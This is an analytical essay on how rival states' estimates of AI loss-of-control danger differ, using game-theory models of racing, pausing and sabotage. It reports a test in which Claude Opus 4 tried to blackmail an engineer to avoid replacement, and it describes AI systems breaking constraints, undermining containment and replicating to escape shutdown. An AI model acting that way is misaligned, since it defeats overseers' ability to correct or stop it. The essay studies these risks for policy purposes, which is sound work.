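# How rival states' estimates of AI danger differ: threshold, position and confidence

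## Shared fear of losing control and the three estimates it depends on

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts against their interests. If the system were capable enough, the harm would spread beyond the country that built it. Two rival states might therefore each hold back from building more capable AI because a loss of control anywhere would ruin both of them. This behaviour can be called shared-fate restraint.

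The rivals that matter most here are the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

Fear of losing control will lead a state to hold back only if it believes the danger is real and fairly close. Two states can differ on this in three ways. They can disagree about the level of capability at which the danger begins (threshold) and about how advanced the rival's systems already are (position), and they can hold their estimates more or less firmly (confidence). This analytical division draws on writing about arms races, deterrence and AI safety, but no published work appears to use it in exactly this form.

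### What loss of control covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the usual definition of loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same wording and adds that humans can cede control passively, or AI systems can actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. A scenario may involve one system or many, and its cause may be an accident or somebody's decision.

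Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe three ways people could lose control of AI. First, armies and companies might hand over one decision after another, because those that refuse fall behind, until switching the systems off would be too disruptive. Second, a single person might release a powerful agent without safeguards. The third, which matters most between rivals, is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped research up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and oversight would have to keep up. They think that if people start such a process at full speed with the safeguards now available, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

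*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of "loss of control" from laws, expert statements and research papers and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while several expert reports suggest there is no clear way to regain control. The playbook sorts scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps requiring vast resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, up to human extinction.

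This sorting matters for two rivals because loss of control endangers both only towards the severe end of the scale. A deviation in one country is a nuisance only to that country. Bounded loss of control might even suit the other side, if the damage stayed where it started. An official who pictures loss of control as a bad industrial accident can therefore sincerely call it a concern and still have no particular reason to hold back because of a shared danger.

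Nobody has yet observed a severe loss of control over AI. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the day lacked the capabilities for it, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found that current systems do use limited control-undermining abilities in some scenarios, but this is only evidence about components of a full loss of control. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cited AI systems that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them. This evidence doesn't settle how close the danger is, so a state that wants to know has to estimate.

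### Fear that the rival wins, and fear that everyone loses

Talk of an AI race mixes two different fears. One is that the rival will build a vastly more capable AI, keep control of it and use it to dominate. The other is that someone, possibly oneself, will build such a system and fail to control it. Rendall and colleagues list both, along with the risk that a race sets off a war. They note that earlier arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken and of stumbling into war, but that the risk of losing control to the weapon itself is new.

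The best-known proposal that draws on both fears is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, from Hendrycks and colleagues. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening retaliation. Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival AI project that threatens them. They would begin with espionage, then escalate to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and, if nothing else worked, physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this because a rival's very powerful AI would endanger a state's survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost control.

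Fear of a rival's victory and fear of shared ruin both give a state reason to oppose the rival's project. For the state's own project, the first is a reason to build faster and the second is a reason to slow down. The two fears also differ for the state's allies, who have much less to fear from its victory. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even allies would have grounds for grave concern if the state started an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them as well.

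MAIM and shared-fate restraint are therefore different mechanisms, although they can operate together. Under MAIM, a state stops because it expects others to sabotage its project. That threat could deter even a government that thought loss of control was nonsense, whereas shared-fate restraint would not affect such a government. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt implausible without the threat of sabotage, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a halt and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

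But belief matters under MAIM too, because a state can expect sabotage whenever any rival *believes* that its project poses an unacceptable risk. That belief may have little to do with what the project is really like. "Superintelligence Strategy" also says that, without coordination, whether states start a recursion depends on how likely they think a loss of control is.

Two states could agree about every technical fact and still set very different limits on the acceptable risk of losing control. The same authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with a story from the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable probability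 at three in a million. A limit of ten per cent would be more than thirty thousand times higher.

### Why informed states might prefer restraint

A common argument for racing to build AI is that if we don't, they will, and that would be worse. According to the post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. If AI development is like this, restraint is hopeless without some outside force.

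In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this is the wrong game. They start from the assumption, made by advocates of a race, that superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all important domains) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A system able to defeat every army on earth would also be among the most dangerous to lose control of. Such an advantage would probably require capabilities to advance very fast, since otherwise the rival would keep pace, and a fast advance leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but it claims that anyone who expects superintelligence to give this advantage should rate the danger higher than someone who doesn't.

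The result is what they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better to hold back if its rival holds back (10 against 2) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on how much each side trusts the other. If a state gives its rival a probability q of holding back, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better once q exceeds one in nine, so these payoffs require rather little trust. This is why they think checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

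But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which already contains an estimate of the danger. If a state put that payoff at 12, because it expected to win alone and keep control of what it had built, the trust dilemma would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma for that state. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, and their conclusion is plausible for two such states. But two states with different estimates may not be playing the same game, and the one that thinks it is in a trust dilemma may be wrong about its opponent.

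The paper's example shows how directly the decision to build depends on these estimates. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and gives itself a 90% chance of controlling it, and so a 10% chance of catastrophe. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than a loss of control. Building carries the lower risk, so a state that thinks only of its own survival would build. If it estimated its own risk of catastrophe at 25%, it would wait.

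In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when states switch from racing to pausing. In their model, two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing for maximum safety. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but may still get there first. If the two are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about the technology, the model gives two switching points. Each state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival once it counts a loss of control as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause while the rival races, it must count the loss as about 8.9 times as bad. Both states race below the lower figure and pause above the higher one. The range between the two figures, which they call Trust, is the trust dilemma. When one state is ahead, there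 can also be a range called Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

This is the closest published model to the one below, but Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a loss of control as an objective quantity that is the same for both players. They also use the same 15% for both. They list differing beliefs about the harm, and uncertainty about who is ahead, as future work.

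Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this shared fear restrains no one. In the model, two players choose when to deploy a powerful AI, and the second to deploy gets roughly nothing. A catastrophe would hit both players, whoever goes first, so its harm drops out when a player compares going first with going second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and finds that a larger catastrophe deters neither player and even widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.

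That does follow if leading and following are the only options, and if the risk is the same whoever deploys. But mutual restraint is a third option, and it avoids the catastrophe. Tan more or less grants this, and attributes the difference from an earlier model to timing. That model, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND, covers the choice before a race begins. In Tan's summary, they found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI (one whose goals are not those its makers intended) exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. So the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The prospect of shared ruin can restrain a state that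 thinks its rival might also hold back, but not one that is sure the rival will deploy anyway. That certainty is itself an estimate, based partly on how the state thinks its rival sees the danger.

### The three estimates

The danger threshold, or "the line" for short, is the level of AI capability beyond which a state expects loss of control to become likely. One government may think that the next generation of systems will cross it, another that it lies several generations off. Rendall and colleagues expect that even those who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. (Some doubt that there is a sharp line at all.)

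Position is how capable the rival's current systems are relative to that threshold. Unlike missiles and aircraft, AI capability is hard to count, as the same three authors observe, and the tests for it are imprecise even when nobody hides anything.

Confidence is how narrow a state's range of plausible values is for the threshold or for its position. The narrower the range, the less new evidence moves the estimate. Two governments can name the same most likely threshold even though only one of them would be very surprised to find it elsewhere.

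Differences in any of the three estimates can produce the same outward behavior, so it helps to separate them. A state that presses ahead may think the danger threshold is high, or that it is low but the state's own systems are still far below it, or it may share its worried rival's best guess but have no doubts about it. The rival would need a different kind of evidence in each case to change that state's mind.

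### A model with invented numbers

A small model makes the separation exact. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not represent any real system or government.

Let capability be a single index, which real AI capability is not. A state's best guess for the danger threshold is T, with a spread of s around it. The spread is a standard deviation, so the state thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true line lies within s of T. Its best guess for the rival's position is x, with a spread of u. If the errors in the two guesses are independent, the chance the state sees that the rival is already past the line is

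Φ((x − T) / √(s² + u²))

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point. Φ(0) is one half, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−3) is about 0.001. When a state weighs its own next step, it knows where that step will land, so x is the landing point and u is zero.

Whether a given chance is too high depends on the stakes. Suppose a successful step is worth 1 to a state, a loss of control is worth −4, and holding back is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the step's expected value is (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p. This is positive when p is below 0.2, so 0.2 is the state's break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe above which it prefers to hold back. In general, the break-even risk is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 1/(1 + 4). A state would arrive at Compton's three in a million only if it counted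 catastrophe as about 333,000 times as bad as success is good.

Each of the following cases lets two states, A and B, differ in one respect only.

| Case | Who judges | Line (centre, spread) | Position or landing point (centre, spread) | Distance from the line, in spreads | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | A, on its next step | 90, 10 | 100, 0 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Threshold only | B, on its next step | 130, 10 | 100, 0 | −3 | 0.001 |
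| Position only | A, on B's systems | 110, 10 | 105, 15 | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| Position only | B, on its own systems | 110, 10 | 85, 0 | −2.5 | 0.006 |
| Confidence only | A, on its next step | 130, 40 | 100, 0 | −0.75 | 0.23 |
| Confidence only | B, on its next step | 130, 10 | 100, 0 | −3 | 0.001 |

In the threshold case, both states are considering a step to 100, and both are equally confident in their estimates. A thinks the threshold is below 100 and sees an 84% chance of disaster. B thinks it is 30 points further on and sees about a one in a thousand chance, so B takes the step while A does not. A's caution does little to protect it because both states would suffer the disaster. By its own estimate, A now faces the 84% risk it
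 declined to take. Rendall and colleagues mention the term "unilateralist's curse" for this pattern, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone.

The two states act differently when their estimates of the danger threshold fall on opposite sides of a break-even point, however small the gap between them. With a spread of 10 and a break-even risk of 0.2, a state refuses the step to 100 if it places the threshold anywhere below about 108. If the two states had estimated 90 and 105, they would have disagreed a good deal about the risk (0.84 against 0.31), but both would have refused the step. With much closer estimates of 107 and 110, the first state would have refused and the second would have gone ahead.

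The position case is about the systems B already has. Both states put the threshold at 110 with equal confidence. B knows it is at 85 and estimates the risk at 0.006. A believes B is at 105, give or take 15, and estimates the risk at 0.39, more than sixty times as high. Most of the gap comes from A's mistaken best guess. If A correctly centred its estimate on 85 but kept the same wide spread, it would put the risk at about 0.08, which is still thirteen times B's figure but would hardly justify panic.

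The break-even risk of 0.2 applies to a state considering its own step, so A's 0.39 should not be compared with it here. B gets the gain if its gamble pays off, while A bears only the possible loss, so A has reason to tolerate much less risk from B's projects than from its own. This case is troubling under MAIM because A has what looks to it like an excellent reason to sabotage a project that B correctly judges, on these numbers, to be well short of the threshold. B will probably take A's talk of danger for a pretext.

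In the confidence case, both states think the danger most likely begins at 130, and both are considering a step to 100. They differ in the spread of their estimates, which is 10 for B and 40 for A. B therefore puts the risk of the step at 0.001 and takes it, while A puts the risk at 0.23 and holds. A would take the step if its spread fell to about 36.

Lower confidence about where the line lies also moves the perceived risk toward one half, but never past it. If a step lands short of the best guess for the line, a wider spread raises the risk, because more of the bell curve then lies before the point where the step lands. If the step lands beyond the best guess, a wider spread lowers the risk. So as long as the break-even risk is under one half, which it is whenever the loss outweighs the gain, doubt can turn a step into a hold but not a hold into a step. For a government that cared more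 about winning than about avoiding ruin, doubt could only make it bolder.

High enough stakes can also make these differences irrelevant. By Compton's standard, every risk in the table is far too high. Even B's one in a thousand is about 450 times his limit, so both states would hold in the threshold case and the confidence case without having to agree on anything else. Differences in the estimates change what states do only when the break-even risk lies between the risks they perceive.

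### What the model leaves out

The formula has only one decision-maker. It calculates a state's risk and compares it with a fixed limit, while the rival does nothing in response. The game from Roussel and colleagues shows that the rival's response can change the decision. With their 15% risk from racing and a loss of 4, the state steps under the break-even rule, since 0.15 is below 0.2. In their game, with evenly matched states as before, a loss of 4 falls between 1.6 and 8.9, so the same state pauses if it expects its rival to pause and races if it expects its rival to race. A state that pauses gives up less than the simple rule assumes if its rival also pauses, because it can still get there later and more safely, but it gives up more if it pauses alone. The formula therefore cannot show how an uncertain line affects two states that watch each other.

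The states in the model also don't learn. Each starts with its estimates and decides once. Real governments would revise their views as they saw test results, accidents and each other's announcements, and confident governments would revise theirs less than unsure ones. The spreads in the model describe only how much a state doubts its estimates at one moment, not where the doubt came from or what would remove it.

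In the model, a loss of control is also all or nothing and equally bad for both sides, which fits only the strict end of the scale from Stix and colleagues. If the more likely accident is a limited one that mostly hurts the country where it starts, the two states face different losses, so their break-even risks differ and their fates are only partly shared.

The most serious omission is probably that danger may rise gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control is most likely to emerge little by little, as AI models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions. If so, there may be no single step that a cautious state could identify and refuse. The formula can imitate this, since its risk rises smoothly with x, but the spread s would then mean something else. In the cases above, s represents a state's uncertainty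 about where a sharp threshold lies, which better evidence could reduce. If the threshold itself is blurred, part of s describes how gradually the danger rises, and that part would remain even if both states had complete knowledge.

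## Threshold: disagreement about where loss of control begins

Two governments can disagree about where the danger begins only if each has some idea of what crossing the line would look like. Specialists have proposed several markers, often called red lines, which are boundaries in AI development that the parties agree not to cross. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that none of these had international consensus. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

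### Candidates for the line

The best-developed candidate for this threshold is the intelligence recursion, AI research with no humans involved. Hendrycks and Khoja say the sign of it would be a huge fleet of AI systems engineering their own successors. Whether a laboratory has reached this point depends on how it divides work between people and AI, so a rival could not detect it from a model's test scores and would have to find out how much the remaining staff still decide. If researchers approved every experiment the AI proposed without really following the reasoning, humans would still be involved and the laboratory would not meet the definition, though it would arguably have passed the point the definition is meant to mark.

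MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines in the MAIM proposal unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise another of its objections, that a recursion could finish in days or weeks and leave rivals no time to respond. They reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that if this proves wrong, states can agree on an earlier line with a wider margin. But an earlier line is harder to defend to a sceptic, because nothing terrible happens when a state crosses it.

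Autonomous replication is another candidate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how a system might copy itself onto hardware it controls, which would make it much harder to shut down. Observers could identify this by finding a working copy on a machine that the developers never authorised and cannot switch off. Replication is easier to identify than a recursion, but if the system is capable enough, it comes too late to serve as a warning because control has already been lost.

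A cautious state would therefore have to rely on what AI systems attempt in tests, which is open to interpretation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail the engineer. Amadori and colleagues add that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities to succeed in such attempts. Whether an official noticed the attempt or the failure would depend on whether they already feared loss of control.

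According to Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have also made voluntary commitments that treat help with biological and cyber weapons as a red line. The 2024 IDAIS-Beijing statement, from a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes red lines as a means of international coordination. One is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Evaluators can test for this by comparing what people can do with and without the system.

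Weapon-related lines mark the point where people could do great harm with an AI that obeys them. A system could cross all of these lines while remaining under perfect control, so two states could sign the same list and still disagree completely about loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can stand in for people at most economic and military tasks, too empty a concept to serve as the threshold for a threat.

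### Why informed people place it differently

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine think that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine think that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose its influence. The replacement doctrine is a looser group of views in which AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies recognisable.

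The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They also agree that nobody could control a superintelligence built before researchers had solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI act on its operators' goals. They disagree about whether the solution will arrive in time. So two governments could share a forecast of AI capabilities, and one would expect to lose control at a level of capability the other wanted to reach.

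Where a state draws the line therefore depends heavily on how much it trusts its own engineers. OpenAI once gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and said it was optimistic but that success was not guaranteed. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, bet that interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. In the same essay he wrote that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, such AI could arrive several years before a reliable way to check it, and Amodei described the situation as a race between the two.

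Governments also tend to trust their own engineers more than a rival's. A government that does so in effect sets two thresholds for loss of control, a higher one for its own laboratories and a lower one for its rival's. Barnett and Scher reject this double standard because they think a superintelligence would probably be misaligned whoever built it, so China building one first would be about as bad as the United States doing so.

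Where a state places the threshold also depends on how fast it expects the final stretch (the "takeoff") to be. Barnett and Scher assume that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and perhaps much faster. A state that expects a takeoff of weeks has to place the threshold before automated research begins, because there would be no chance to stop partway. If it expected ten years, it could let that research begin and monitor it.

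Many in the replacement camp doubt that present methods lead to such systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that large language models cannot reach AGI, and the researcher François Chollet thought that scaling them up would automate a lot of valuable work without producing intelligence. These statements date from 2025 or earlier. Anyone who still holds this view places the threshold after a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made yet, and believes that building larger versions of current systems does not bring it closer.

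Amadori and colleagues also reproduce a list of the probabilities that well-known figures give to extinction through loss of control. LeCun gives 0%, Amodei 10–25% (which includes deliberate misuse), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, above 95%. At the break-even risk of 0.2 from the first section, LeCun would go ahead and Christiano and Yudkowsky would not. Amodei could decide either way, because his range extends both below and above 0.2.

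These figures are rough, however. The list puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50% because he told an interviewer he was "kind of 50-50" on whether to be optimistic, while another footnote in the same paper gives his estimate as 10–20% for extinction within thirty years. The doctrines also overlap. The paper cites Amodei in support of both dominance and replacement, and he signed a statement that it lists under extinction, so a minister advised by him alone could adopt any of the three.

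These disagreements also affect deterrence. A threat of sabotage could work even on a government that thinks loss of control is nonsense, but only if that government believes the threat. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, lists assumptions behind the idea of a decisive lead in AI, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond a certain point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. A government that also rejects these assumptions sees little at stake, and will struggle to believe that anyone would attack a data centre over AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be just as alert to these arguments as American analysts are. They may be, but they could know the arguments and still disagree about where the threshold lies.

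### If there is no single line

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that there will be any identifiable threshold. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that superintelligence will emerge "from a thousand incremental steps" and very unevenly, with some fields advancing quickly and others, such as biology or strategic decision-making, too complex for intelligence alone to transform quickly. Progress will probably also require new methods, which would make it more uneven still. On this view, there is no obvious moment to launch the sabotage that MAIM relies on, and each side would study the other with near paranoia. Mazarr would rather have the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch them closely, keep pace with them, and above all make their own societies hard to hurt.

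Mazarr mostly argues against expecting a sudden leap to military dominance. Mazarr is less reassuring about loss of control, and expects a long series of separate dangerous incidents, some of them grave. The danger can therefore be serious even though it has no sharp starting point, so a state has to decide how much danger to accept instead of looking for where it starts.

A risk that rises smoothly with capability can set a definite stopping point, much as a sharp threshold would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that state A thinks the next step in capability carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and that the chance doubles with each step after it. If A refuses any step riskier than 20%, it will take the eighth (12.8%) and refuse the ninth (25.6%). If B has the same limit but thinks every step is a quarter as dangerous as A does, it will stop two steps later, after the tenth, which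 A thinks carries a 51% chance of catastrophe.

If the hazard grew by only a tenth with each step instead of doubling, the same fourfold disagreement would put the two stopping points 14 or 15 steps apart. Gradual danger therefore gives rivals more room to differ, and it also lets risk build up unnoticed. Each of A's eight acceptable steps carries at most a 13% chance of catastrophe, but together they carry a 23% chance.

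The risks that Root added to a race model were cumulative, so that result lends some support to the idea that states can cooperate without a definite threshold. Uneven capabilities are a harder problem. A risk curve has to be plotted against some measure of capability, and if a system is superhuman at programming but mediocre at deceiving people, two states may not even agree on whether it is more advanced than its predecessor. A state also cannot tell its rival to stop at a point on a private curve.

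### How a shared cost produces four worlds

In their game of racing and pausing, Roussel and colleagues put a number on how bad a loss of control would be, and this makes it possible to see what happens when two states use different numbers. The game has four main variables:

- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- W, the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 second place is as good as first.
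- C, the cost of a loss of control, in units where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

A fifth quantity is the chance that a winner who raced keeps control of the result. Roussel and colleagues call it s, but s already stands for a spread here, so this section uses g. They set g at 0.85, and they base the 15% risk of losing control on surveys. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its g is 1.

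If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^k, where k = (1 − g)/σ. A safe winner gets 1, a safe loser gets 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both of them C. State i's expected payoff against state j is therefore

Pr(i wins) × [gᵢ − (1 − gᵢ)C] + Pr(j wins) × [gⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − gⱼ)C]

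The first section gave results for σ = 0.1. Now let σ be 0.2, with the states level and the winner taking everything. Then k is 0.75, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins 68% of the time. The payoffs, rounded, are:

| State's choice | Rival's choice | Chance of catastrophe | State's payoff | If C = 3 | If C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
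| Race | Pause | 0.102 | 0.577 − 0.102C | 0.272 | 0.526 |
| Pause | Race | 0.102 | 0.321 − 0.102C | 0.015 | 0.270 |
| Race | Race | 0.150 | 0.425 − 0.150C | −0.025 | 0.350 |

Pausing alongside a pausing rival becomes the better choice once C reaches about 0.76, and pausing against a racing rival once C reaches about 2.16. The general formulas, with P for a state's chance of winning when both choose alike, are

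W(1 − e^(−k))(1 − P)/(1 − g) − 1 for the lower point

gW(e^k − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − g) − 1 for the upper point

Roussel and colleagues use these switching points to define four "worlds". Two appeared in the first section: Trust, which lies between the two points, and Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The other two are Preemption, in which both states race, and Safe Harmony, in which both pause. Subversion requires one state to be ahead, because a leader can be careful and probably still win, while the laggard's best hope is to cut corners.

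With σ at 0.1 the two points were 1.6 and 8.9, so greater uncertainty makes pausing much easier. Roussel and colleagues attribute this to neither side being sure that a sprint would succeed. In the equations for level states, σ acts only through k, and doubling σ halves the advantage gained from haste. σ represents uncertainty about who would win, not about how dangerous the technology is.

### When each state has its own cost

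Roussel and colleagues give both players the same C. The extension below, which is not theirs, keeps their equations and the values above but gives each state its own C.

In the table's two columns, State A has C = 3 and State B has C = 0.5. A pauses whatever B does, since 0.500 is greater than 0.272 and 0.015 is slightly greater than −0.025. B races whatever A does. B therefore wins two times out of three, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. This looks like Subversion, but the difference in belief is enough to produce it even though neither state is ahead.

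B gains little from racing alone, which it values at 0.526, compared with 0.500 for a mutual pause. By A's estimate, B racing alone would lower A's value from 0.500 to 0.015. If A could offer B something worth a little more than 0.026 of a safe win, and check that B kept its side of the deal, both would be better off without either changing its mind about the danger.

The other combinations follow from the same two switching points, provided that each state knows where the other stands:

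| | B's cost below 0.76 | B's cost 0.76 to 2.16 | B's cost above 2.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's cost below 0.76** | Both race | Both race | A races, B pauses |
| **A's cost 0.76 to 2.16** | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| **A's cost above 2.16** | A pauses, B races | Both pause | Both pause |

A moderately worried state races if its rival is unworried and pauses if its rival is very worried, so a rise in concern on one side may change nothing. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But the polls they cite are of Americans, and if only one of two unworried states becomes moderately worried, both still race.

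A state's mistake about its rival's beliefs can do as much damage as a real difference between their beliefs. Suppose both states have C = 1.5, so that each would pause if the other did. If A wrongly believes that B is at 0.5, it expects B to race, so it races too and gets a payoff of 0.20 instead of the 0.50 from a mutual pause. Pausing makes sense for A only if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that B will pause.

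C is only a proxy for the danger threshold. A government that places the threshold far off may agree that extinction would be dreadful but think it unlikely. Like a state with a low C, it expects to lose less by racing. Suppose states A and B both count a catastrophe as three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3), but A sees a 15% risk in racing and B sees 2.5%. B's expected loss from a race is then 3 × 0.025 = 0.075, the same as for a state that sees a 15% risk and has C = 0.5.

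Another approach is to vary the perceived risk directly, without the proxy, while keeping C at 3 for both states and the speed advantage of racing unchanged. A state then races whatever its rival does if it sees a risk below about 6.6%, and pauses whatever its rival does if it sees a risk above about 12.3%. On the bell curve from the first section, with a spread of 10 and a step to 100, those risks correspond to best guesses of about 115 and 112 for the danger threshold. A difference of four points can therefore be enough for one state to race and the other to pause, if the first state's best guess is above that range and the second's is below it.

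Both states might pause if losing the race were less bad. If the loser of a safe race kept 30% of the prize (W = 0.7), the switching points would fall to 0.23 and 1.22. B, still at C = 0.5, would then be a follower and would pause because A pauses in any case.

### A rival model, and beliefs about timing

RAND's model gives a bleaker answer about what a worried state does when its rival is not worried. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Their letters also clash with those above, so let V be the advantage of arriving first over arriving second, y the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one, and L the harm that both suffer if either accelerates. Against a restrained rival, accelerating pays when

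(½ − y)V > L

If V is 10 and y is 0.3, the left side is 2. Mutual restraint is stable once L exceeds 2, so the harm has to outweigh only the part of the prize that a country would gain by accelerating. Against an accelerating rival, however, a country does better to accelerate no matter how large L is. The harm will happen anyway, and restraint would only lower the country's chance of being first.

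Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks and benefits, which they name as a limitation. If one country believes L is 3 and the other believes it is 1, the second accelerates, and the first sees this and accelerates too. In Roussel and colleagues' game, by contrast, a sufficiently worried state would have paused alone.

The models give different results because Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's system is dangerous, so a careful state can prevent the catastrophe by winning, while Abraham and colleagues assume that a single hasty project causes the harm whoever finishes first. The second assumption seems closer to the truth if a reckless rival would carry on after losing, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real-world loser might. The lone pause was already a fragile result, since A preferred it by only 0.04.

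Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. AGI arrives in any given round with a fixed probability, and each country earns interim returns until it does. Beliefs about timing then matter separately from beliefs about harm. If the haste gain is still 2 and both countries put L at 3, each would be willing to hold back in a single round. But if accelerating alone also earns an extra 0.2 in every round before AGI arrives, and each country must choose one pace for the whole race, holding back against a restrained rival is better only for a country that puts the chance of arrival above one in six per round. A country that puts the chance at 30% therefore holds back, while one that puts it at 10% accelerates for the interim returns, even though both think the catastrophe would be equally bad.

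## Position: disagreement about how far the rival has got

Two governments can agree on where loss of control begins and still disagree about how close one of them has come to it. Each can question its own engineers and test its own systems, but must infer the rival's position from the rival's publications, satellite images and spies' reports.

### Why a state knows its own systems better

AI companies often have better models than the ones they sell. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anyone who had judged Anthropic by its public models the day before would have underestimated its progress. A company wants to sell its models eventually, which limits how long it hides them, but a secret military project has no release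 date.

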